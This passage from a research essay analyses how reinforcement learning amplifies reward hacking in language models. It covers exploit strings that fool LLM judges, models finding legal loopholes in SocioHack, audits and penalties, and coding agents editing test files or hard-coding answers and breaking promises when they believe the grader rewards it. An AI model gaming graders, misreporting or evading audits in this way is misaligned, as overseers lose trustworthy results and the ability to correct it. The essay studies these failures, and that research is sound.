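where η is the step size. If an exploit starts at 1 in 100 and its log-odds grow by 0.1 per step, it reaches one half after 46 steps. If it starts at 1 in 100,000, it takes 115 steps. An exploit a thousand times rarer thus takes only two and a half times as long, because rarity affects the delay through its logarithm.

The ordinary policy gradient is much slower with rare behaviours. It multiplies each logit's change by the current probability of that behaviour, so the log-odds grow at a rate of 2η·p_e·p_h·(r_e − r_h). With η(r_e − r_h) set to 0.1 in both cases, the number of steps needed to reach one half is:

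| Starting probability of the exploit | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46 | about 540 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | about 5,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 115 | about 500,000 |

The two columns use different kinds of step, so comparisons are useful only within each column. Under the ordinary gradient, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/p.

Given unlimited time, training with the ordinary gradient still ends with the best-rewarded behaviour. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for a policy that chooses among fixed behaviours. They also show that if two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. In their main experiment, they taught a billion-parameter model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob"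 the rest. Alice answered questions with one label and refused those with another, and Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions with Alice's label then pushed the probability of answering as Alice almost to 1, although the reward depended only on correct answers. Amplification was easy here because both behaviours were already common.

### Why finite sampling is harsher

The calculations above use the exact average reward of every behaviour, including those the policy hardly ever produces. But actual training uses a finite sample of rollouts. If none of them contains the exploit, no update can reinforce it directly, and updates that reinforce other behaviours tend to lower its probability.

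Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often this happens. Let μ be the probability that a rollout earns the reward by any route, τ the probability that it earns it in one particular rare way, and N the number of rollouts in a group. The chance that the group changes the policy without containing the rare behaviour is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare behaviour is absent. The other two remove the groups in which every rollout succeeds without it or every rollout fails, because equal rewards produce no update.

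Suppose a quarter of rollouts earn the reward, and 1 per cent of all rollouts earn it in the rare way. With two rollouts per group, 36 per cent of groups change the policy while missing the rare behaviour. The figure is 82 per cent with eight rollouts, 72 per cent with 32, and 8 per cent with 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare behaviour. The sizes in between, which are common in practice, most often change the policy without including it.

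Plyusov and colleagues wanted to stop models from losing rare but correct solutions. The same arithmetic applies to exploits because the update uses only the reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the threshold for this loss at a probability of about one divided by the group size. Solutions much rarer than that usually go unsampled and lose probability to those that are sampled.

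Honest progress can therefore keep the policy from trying an exploit, even one that would have earned more. Similarly, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that in simple choice problems, an algorithm that commits too quickly to whatever it has sampled can fail to reach the best option. An early exploit can also keep the policy from trying honest solutions.

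### Predicting which loophole comes first

If an exploit needs repeated rewards to become a habit, the exploit that is rewarded fastest should be the one that does. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this idea in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was learning to solve math problems. The reward came from a *judge*, a second language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges mark a response as correct even if it consists only of "{" or "Thought process:".

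Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind and measured two things for each before training. One was *propensity*, the share of the starting policy's responses that followed the pattern. The other was the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of problems on which it accepted the pattern as correct. Together these give the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded rollouts per step that show it:

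exposure = rollouts per step × propensity × false-positive rate

In one run with 256 rollouts per step, a false claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") appeared in 2.13 per cent of responses, and the judge accepted it 61 per cent of the time. Its exposure, the expected number of accepted responses per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3.

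The original model almost never produced these patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and its share changed from one to the next of three starting policies. A pattern could therefore be rare in one run and more common in another while the judge's susceptibility to it stayed the same.

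They then did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three runs with nothing planted. They counted an exploit as established when the share of test responses that used it, and that the judge wrongly accepted, rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. An exploit became established in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs, and the highest propensity in only two.

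A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9 per cent on a balanced set of right and wrong answers, and the model it was built from scored 93.3 per cent. The policy exploited the more accurate judge from all three starting points, but the other from only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems, and the other on 13 per cent.

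A stricter test used six further runs with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure named the winner in all six. Three of the runs show how the two factors trade off:

| Run | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First to take hold? |
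|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Claim of correctness with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, at step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| C | Claim of correctness with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| C | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

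In the main runs, each exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its onset. In an institution, by contrast, a head teacher who sees a trick work once can adopt it the next day and explain it to colleagues. The policy needed hundreds of successes, but it could collect them within a few hours.

Doubling an exploit's exposure roughly halved the time to onset, as expected under the ordinary gradient. The rank correlation between exposure and onset had a strength of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the logarithmic formula, but 14 onsets are too few to settle which of the two growth laws fits better. The six later runs also reached onset in about two-thirds of the predicted time, so the predicted order of exploits is more reliable than the predicted onset times.

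Exposure predicts only the first exploit to take hold. In run B, "Thought process:" became established ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by step 300. Once one exploit appears in most of a group's responses, the average reward rises, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain further. Fixing a known loophole may also only change which exploit takes over. In two runs, the researchers made the reward reject the exploit that had previously taken over, and another pattern did so only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

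A model's propensity to game its reward can also change before any exploit has taken hold. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's normal score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In the runs that led to gaming, it began between step 68 and step 478, and it began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. On instruction-following tasks, good answers were slightly more likely than poor ones to contain the rewarded words, and gaming began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and gaming began at step 478. A plausible explanation is that updates meant to reinforce good answers also reinforced whatever else those answers contained.

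The experiment also distinguishes discovering an exploit from amplifying it. Most of the exploits spread rapidly after onset. The exception was a required layout, which the model produced only 66 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. An exploit that is easy to reward can still spread slowly because the model isn't good at it.

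### Why hard tasks matter

In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no exploit took hold, even at an exposure as high as 9.4. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, seven pairs showed exploitation only on the hard set, and none showed it only on the easy set.

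The explanation lies in how GRPO compares rollouts. In a group of eight, if a share q of the rollouts earns the reward, each of them receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

The 7 and the 8 come from a slightly different definition of the standard deviation than the one in the first section. If an exploit is the only success in its group, its advantage is about 2.5. If six honest solutions also succeed, it is about 0.35. In the early training steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. They accepted the planted patterns equally often on both, but the advantage of each success was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

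An exploit therefore gains only if it succeeds more often than the policy's average attempt. In one run, Lyu and colleagues expected the fake system notice to win, but the judge accepted it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the starting policy's answers overall. It had almost no advantage and never took hold. A school that already meets its target has little reason to cheat, and GRPO produces much the same effect without any motive. The easy and hard problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

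### What many trials do not guarantee

The most important counter-evidence comes from the model without planted patterns. In one run, it trained against a judge that other researchers had seen a policy exploit. It produced five exploiting responses in 76,800 rollouts, and no exploit took hold in 300 steps. No exploit took hold in the three main runs without planted patterns either. In an earlier sample of 174,760 responses, 19 followed any of the patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that took hold first. At that exposure, the timing formula from the planted runs would put onset beyond step 10,000, but this estimate extends far outside the data and assumes that the patterns don't die out first.

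The exploit responses appeared, so the model had discovered them, but training hadn't amplified them. The planted runs show what happens once an exploit is common enough, but not how it becomes common. They also used one small model, 14 known patterns and three main starting policies.

Other models vary in the same way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine given numbers into a target number, and let them edit both the problem file and the test file. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which happened to contain cheating. Several then began to exploit the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates above 80 per cent, although one model with 8 billion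 parameters still hardly cheated. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, two of the eight combinations of task and bonus never led to gaming, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the rarity of the rewarded features.

Repeated trials guarantee that an agent will eventually find an exploit only if its chance of doing so on each trial stays above some fixed level. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because updates from trials without the exploit can make it rarer. Finding the exploit once doesn't guarantee that it will become a habit, and the exploit that does become a habit may not be the most rewarding or the most harmful one.

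A capable model may work out an exploit, whereas the arithmetic above assumes it finds one by chance. In Khalifa and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes rewrote the checking code or made it always return "True" when it couldn't find a correct answer, although nobody had planted that behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a similar case in which reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, gamed a chess set-up. Training may itself develop this ability. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that models learn to predict what the proxy will accept before any reward hacking is visible.

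On a task that such a model finds difficult, p could be closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10, a group of eight rollouts would have a 57 per cent chance of containing the exploit at least once. Most of the honest attempts in the group would probably fail, so the exploit would also receive a large advantage.

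## Does reinforcement learning find the loopholes that people found in real rules?

People have spent years looking for loopholes in drug laws, tax codes and airline contracts, and later amendments show many of the loopholes they found. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* uses this history as a test. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to score as highly as it could under the older versions. The model's strategies matched 61 per cent of the missing amendments. However, the same model matched 54 per cent without this training when the researchers sampled an equal number of strategies from it.

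### How the test works

The 32 real sets of rules belong to SocioHack, a benchmark of 72 simulated environments. Another 20 are synthetic institutions with planted loopholes, such as a school system that can raise its graduation rate by pushing out weak pupils. The last 20 move the rules of those synthetic institutions to fictional worlds.

The policy is Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, then writes a plan in ordinary prose. The researchers prompt it to pursue a high score and don't mention loopholes. The model almost never refused this request, but it often refused when they asked it outright to "hack this system".

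A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the institution. It identifies which actions from a hidden list the plan contains, uses hidden instructions to work out their consequences, and adds up the points. When a plan exploits a loophole, Gemini writes a *patch*, a new rule against that exploit, which the researchers add to the next prompt. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward, so repeating a known exploit earns nothing. A plan that obeys every patch earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group. The highest rewards therefore go to plans that find new, higher-scoring exploits.

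The policy trains for ten steps on each environment, with six rollouts per step. Gemini then compares the policy's strategies with the real amendments, which the policy never saw. *Recall* is the share of amendments that at least one strategy matches, and *precision* is the share of strategies that match an amendment.

### A drug law with a missing limit

One of the 32 environments is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, a 1984 American law on generic drugs. If the maker of a patented drug sues a company that wants to sell a generic copy, the regulator generally has to wait up to 30 months before approving the copy. Congress intended this delay to give the courts time to settle the dispute without keeping cheaper drugs off the market for long. But the law didn't limit the number of delays, so one generic application could face several in succession. In 2003 Congress limited each application to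 one.

The first patch in the model's training run closed this same loophole. The next patches restricted settlements in which the patent holder pays a generic company to delay its product. The Supreme Court opened such settlements to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches covered ways to extend protection by making small changes to a drug. Bills to restrict some of these practices were before Congress but had not passed by 2026.

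The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning tends to find loopholes in the order in which institutions closed them. The evidence for this is thin, because they trace the order only in this one environment. It contains just two dated reforms, so a random order would match the real one half the time.

Even a consistent pattern could arise because a language model is more likely to mention loopholes that people have written more about. Lawyers and journalists have had ten more years to write about the loophole that Congress closed in 2003 than about the 2013 ruling. Lyu and colleagues predicted which exploit would take hold first partly from how often the starting policy already produced it. The most profitable loopholes may also be the first that regulators notice and the first to earn a high reward.

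### What training added

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the weights unchanged. All four had the same budget of 60 rollouts per environment.

| Method | What it does | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Samples all 60 plans at once, with no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterative prompting | Samples in ten rounds and adds patches to the prompt | 42.81% | 79.32% |
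| Evolutionary search | Asks the model to combine and alter high-scoring plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | Adds patches to the prompt and updates the weights | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per environment. If that is right, the trained policy matched 196 of 320 amendments and plain sampling matched 172, a difference of less than one per environment. Plain sampling therefore achieved most of the trained policy's recall without any training.

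The comparison with iterative prompting is more favourable to reinforcement learning, which leads by 18 points. Both methods put patches in the prompt, but only reinforcement learning changed the weights, and the researchers conclude that weight updates move the search on to new weaknesses. Part of the gap may have another cause. The first strategy found in each run matched, on average, 44 per cent of the amendments under reinforcement learning and 32 per cent under iterative prompting. Both methods start from the same weights, and no update takes place until after the first six plans, so learning can't explain the difference where the first strategy came from those plans.

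A single strategy can match many amendments because the plans are broad. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment. A separate run on the same rules lasted ten times as long, but all its strategies together matched only seven. Luck evidently has a large effect on the results for individual environments, although averaging over 32 of them reduces it.

Sixty rollouts is also very little training, since exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs needed hundreds of rewards to take hold. Most of the loopholes SocioHack's policy found were therefore probably quite likely to appear in the original model's answers. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) is consistent with this. It found that models given a goal and an ambiguous instruction can, without further training, exploit the ambiguity in favour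 of the goal.

Training may affect how far or how often a model uses an exploit more than whether it can think of one. In a SocioHack environment about social media, iterative prompting reached a top score of 720, while reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, cites a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On one set of tool-use tasks, R1-Zero gamed the reward 13.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The survey treats this result as suggestive because it comes from one model family and one benchmark.

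The SocioHack researchers repeated their training on four other open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and got recalls of 46 to 52 per cent, so the ability is not limited to one model. But they give no results for sampling from these models without training, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. All four trained models had lower recall than the original 30-billion-parameter model had without training.

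### Where patches push the search

Each patch removes the reward for a known exploit, much as Fuchs and colleagues did with known shots in their hockey game. The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 steps in five environments to see whether the policy would eventually run out of loopholes.

| Environment | Distinct loopholes found | Step with the highest score | Plans that passed all patches at the end |
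|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The policy found loopholes throughout, though many were variants of earlier ones. A patch often banned the visible detail that had earned points but not the mechanism behind it, and later plans used the same mechanism while obeying the patch's wording. In the school example, a rule against pushing out weak pupils in their final term would still let the school push them out a term earlier.

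The researchers describe this as an endless contest between exploits and patches, but their results are more encouraging for the people writing the patches. Scores peaked early in most environments and then declined. In the airline ticket environment, the best score came at step 0, before any update to the weights. In four of the five environments, no plan complied with all the accumulated patches by the last step.

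That isn't necessarily a success for regulation, because the drug-patent rules had 58 new clauses by then. If no plan passes, the policy may still be attempting banned exploits, or the patches may have become so broad that they also forbid honest plans. A regulator would need to know which, but recall and scores don't distinguish the two.

Heavier penalties made less difference than patches. Some scoring systems deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points when a social-media platform suspends an account. When the researchers multiplied these deductions by up to 20, the policy took longer to find its first loophole, but its final recall hardly changed. However, recall counts a loophole even if the policy tries it only once, so it doesn't measure whether penalties would discourage regular use, which is much of what real sanctions are for.

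The researchers also changed the training method in three environments. Making the policy's word choices less random lowered average recall the most, from 0.70 to 0.57. Penalising movement away from the starting policy had almost no effect.

### Had the model already read about these loopholes?

Qwen may have already known about many of the loopholes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model gains much of its knowledge by learning to predict huge amounts of text. The researchers built the historical environments from news reports, forums and policy documents, and similar text may well have been in Qwen's pretraining data. This could explain the high recall of untrained sampling. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, calls the results "totally unsurprising" because he regards the tasks as essentially tests of capability.

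The fictional environments partly address this objection. They keep the rules of the synthetic ones but replace familiar institutions with fictional ones, such as magical academies and guilds. The trained policy's recall was 52 per cent on both sets, so it didn't depend on recognisable names. But the planted loopholes follow ten types that scholars had already described, and a model can learn those types from pretraining. Untrained sampling did better than reinforcement learning on the fictional set, with a recall of 61 per cent. A more direct test would move the 32 real regulations to invented worlds and measure how much recall fell.

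The best evidence that training taught something general is that it transferred between the sets. The researchers trained a policy only on the historical environments and tested it on the other two sets. Its best checkpoint had recall more than 15 points higher than policies trained directly on those sets, which puts its recall on the fictional environments above 67 per cent, higher than that of untrained sampling. Since this was the best of several checkpoints, a typical one would have done less well.

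Reinforcement learning can also find a loophole without training on text. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which agents learn to work and trade while a second learning program, the planner, sets their taxes. The agents are not language models and start with no knowledge of tax avoidance. Each run has ten tax periods. When the tax rate was lower on top incomes, the agents learned to alternate between periods of high and low earnings, which lowered their average tax rate.

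When the tax rate falls as income rises, an agent can lower its total tax by earning its income in one period instead of spreading it over two. Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 20 each time, or 40 in total. If it earns 100 in one period and nothing in the next, it pays 20 on the first 50 coins and 5 on the rest, or 25 in total. The agents found this strategy through trial and reward alone. A follow-up paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that the planner improved the balance between equality and productivity despite such gaming.

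A learner can therefore game rules without pretraining, but pretraining probably explains how Qwen could find so many loopholes in 60 attempts.

### What the simulation leaves out

Gemini scores the plans, writes the patches and decides which strategies match the real amendments, so its mistakes could affect both the training and the results. Human annotators agreed with its matching decisions on 93 of 100 pairs and accepted its reading of a plan's actions in 90 per cent of their judgements.

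The policy might still have been exploiting Gemini's preferences instead of weaknesses in the rules. To check, the researchers showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right only 54 per cent of the time and tended to choose whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence against the concern, but the evidence is weak because a training update can reinforce whatever the simulator rewards, whether or not the model can predict the score when asked.

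None of these checks shows that a plan would work in a real legal system. A plan in SocioHack fails if it breaks the wording of a patch, whereas a judge can also consider the law's purpose. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find apparently unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. The researchers write that courts "absorb most exploits through interpretation", but they expect AI to reveal many more vulnerabilities.

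A July 2026 essay, *can we rely on law*, explains how courts can stop people from profiting from loopholes. Besides precise rules, legal systems have broad standards, such as the principle that substance matters more than form. Many countries also have general anti-avoidance rules, which let a court cancel the tax savings from an artificial arrangement. The patches in the SocioHack simulation have no equivalent, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much a loophole would earn.

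SocioHack also patches loopholes much faster than real lawmakers do. Its patches take effect at the next training step, but Congress took 19 years to limit the delays under the Hatch–Waxman Act. Courts are slow too, and the essay argues that broad standards work best when unusual cases are rare enough for judges to consider individually. If cheap AI advice gave many companies plausible workarounds at once, they could keep using them while the courts worked through the cases.

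## What changes when the pressure to game involves no intent?

Much of what restrains gaming in institutions depends on what people think. When a court strikes down an artificial tax arrangement, it usually considers what the taxpayer was trying to achieve. People also hold back because they fear punishment or disgrace, follow professional norms, or doubt that they would get away with it. An update in reinforcement learning involves no intentions, fears or beliefs. But some trained models now adjust their behaviour to what they believe a *grader*, the program or model that scores their work, will reward.

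### An update without motives

GRPO is one of the *policy-gradient* methods. In their simplest form, each rollout changes the weights by

change in weights = step size × advantage × gradient of ln(probability of the rollout)

Moving the weights along the gradient makes that rollout more probable. The formula has no term for why the policy produced it. Suppose two rollouts of the median task both hard-code the three answers. In one, the model first writes that the tests cover only three lists and nobody will look further. In the other, it adds the answers as a shortcut for common inputs and leaves the bug in place. Both pass, so both get the same advantage, and the remark that nobody will look further becomes more probable along with the code. The update can reinforce hard-coding even if the model has no beliefs about the grader, but it also reinforces any reasoning about the grader that precedes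 a reward.

Small models can learn dishonest habits this way. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against one of two reward models, neither of which could check facts. They asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Before training, the two starting policies invented details in 83 and 95 per cent of their answers. Training against the first reward model, which favoured confident, specific claims, raised this to between 97 and 100 per cent. Training against the second, which favoured displays of diligence, cut it to 17 and 30 per cent. But those policies didn't answer 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

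The researchers also compared responses of similar quality that had earned very different rewards, and found that none of them addressed the grader. The same starting models learned to fabricate or to evade depending on which the reward model scored higher, which can be explained without any intention to deceive.

### Does training make a model want reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a model on reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to seize it, because training has reinforced dealing with rubbish and not thinking about the button. Turner calls an agent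 a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He doesn't expect policy-gradient training to produce one by default.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, the updates favour reaching red objects as much as they favour earning reward.

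Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied beneath the essay that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will score higher by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favour the first approach. Trying to complete the task would score as well only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches are enough to favour reward-seeking, because a model rated by people can almost always gain a little by working out what they will rate highest. Steve Byrnes took a middle position, preferring to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, since other features of training can outweigh a slightly higher score.

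The replies are stronger for language models than for the robot. Most proxies have loopholes, where pursuing reward and doing the task lead to different actions. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed models that are pretrained first. Pretraining text includes discussion of rewards and graders, so reasoning about them can appear in early rollouts and be reinforced. His account of what an update does still holds, but it doesn't rule out a model that pursues reward.

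### Penalties and threats

In Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, a would-be offender weighs the gain against the expected fine, which is the probability of being fined times the size of the fine. A person can make that calculation after reading a notice, even if nobody has ever paid the fine. But a penalty in training changes a policy only if the policy produces rollouts that the grader penalises.

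An audit can penalise very few of the rollouts that use an exploit. Suppose a training step has 512 rollouts, 1 per cent of them use an exploit, and an audit checks 2 per cent of all rollouts. Over ten steps, the audit will penalise about one exploiting rollout, and about 50 others will keep their reward.

A larger penalty may not help. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight, one rollout receives −F and the other seven receive 0. The mean is −F/8 and the standard deviation is √7F/8, so F cancels and the penalised rollout's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 5 or 50. The other seven rollouts each get about +0.4, including any that used the exploit and escaped the audit.

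Wang, Du and colleagues tested Becker's theory with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so larger fines produced larger updates. Each audited rollout received a more reliable evaluator's score instead of the proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The researchers kept p × F at 1 in every run with fines. Afterwards, two judge models compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

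| Share of rollouts audited | Fine per point of overrating | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The results depended on more than the expected fine, which was the same in all three runs with fines. Rare, severe audits barely improved on having none. They produced advantages as low as −28.7, compared with −7.5 for the most frequent audits, so a few fined rollouts dominated the updates. Part of the benefit of frequent audits may come from using the better evaluator more often. The run without fines suggests that this part is small, but that run used only the 5 per cent rate.

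Criminologists have also found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. That effect depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. These policies had no information about audits, so the more likely explanation for them is that frequent penalties give a steadier training signal.

Not knowing what triggers an inspection may keep a taxpayer well within the rules, but this doubt has a weaker counterpart in reinforcement learning. When Wang, Du and colleagues audited only rollouts on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold, 3.7 per cent more disagreement scores than expected fell just below it, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. The difference could be chance, and the policy didn't escape audits overall. Still, a policy could learn to stay below a threshold without knowing the rule.

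### Norms and warnings in a trained model

Nothing in the reinforcement learning update corresponds to professional norms or shame, but a model can still pick up norms from its pretraining text, which is full of rules, excuses and disapproval, and a prompt can state a rule. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used criminological theories to test how seven already trained models respond to such cues.

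In the first test, which posed hypothetical dilemmas at work, the models chose the improper shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when answering as themselves. When told to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it in either condition, and it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals when told to assume human impulses.

Ozer and Nti then gave the models 20 small coding tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would count as done when all the tests passed. A model cheated if it edited the test file or made its code pass the contradictory test. In half the runs, they also warned the models that a human auditor would review every file change.

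| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning | Cheating runs that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | None to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | None to explain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

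GPT-5.6 Sol's moral reasons in the dilemmas therefore did not predict its conduct in the coding tasks. The results also suggest that a threat alone can restrain some models that read it, although the evidence is mixed. In the planned analysis of five models, the warning's overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini later.

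In the dilemmas, DeepSeek and Qwen had cited the fear of getting caught more often than the other models did. Yet the warning changed their reasoning without reducing their cheating. The share of Qwen's cheating runs in which it considered detection rose from 17 to 62 per cent. One Qwen agent that edited the test file reasoned that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary".

The effects of pressure were mixed too. Among the three of the original five models that cheated, a history of failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent, while under a threat of shutdown the rate was 67 per cent. The combined effect of pressure was also not statistically significant in the planned test after correction.

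Ozer and Nti measured models' self-control with a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier set of answers. The researchers think the models treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, the test measures responsiveness to conversational cues more than a stable trait like human self-control.

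The study is also weak evidence about motive. In 97 per cent of cheating runs, the model's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification, and in 34 per cent it described the model's own approach as a hack, hard-coding or cheating. But the instructions conflicted, and when Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and permitting the model to report the conflict, no model cheated in 280 runs. Much of the cheating apparently came from uncertainty about which instruction mattered more. The models' excuses don't indicate guilt either, since the models could have learned them from human writing.

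Telling agents not to cheat doesn't always stop them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), coding agents that seldom cheated on the tests when working alone began to do so in teams after a single cheat had been accepted, even though every agent's instructions prohibited it. A warning from an honest agent reduced the cheating, but most agents still cheated. A plausible explanation is that the agents learned from the accepted cheat what the system actually rewarded, and gave this more weight than the rule.

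### Measuring reward-seeking

To find out whether models follow what they believe is rewarded, researchers have to change that belief and see what happens. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require this, because a model can repeat a learned exploit without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

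The method starts with two copies of a model. The researchers train both on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy reads that the grader prefers one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy reads the reverse. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers calculate

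grader gap = rate of a feature when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

The second authority is there to rule out another explanation. A model that reads only about the grader's preference might assume users share it and change its code to please them.

As a check, the researchers measured models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points in the version trained to game the tests. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents hadn't mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than a few specific exploits.

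The researchers then measured four checkpoints from a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The researchers gave the two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about whether the grader or the leadership valued honesty over finishing the task.

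| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
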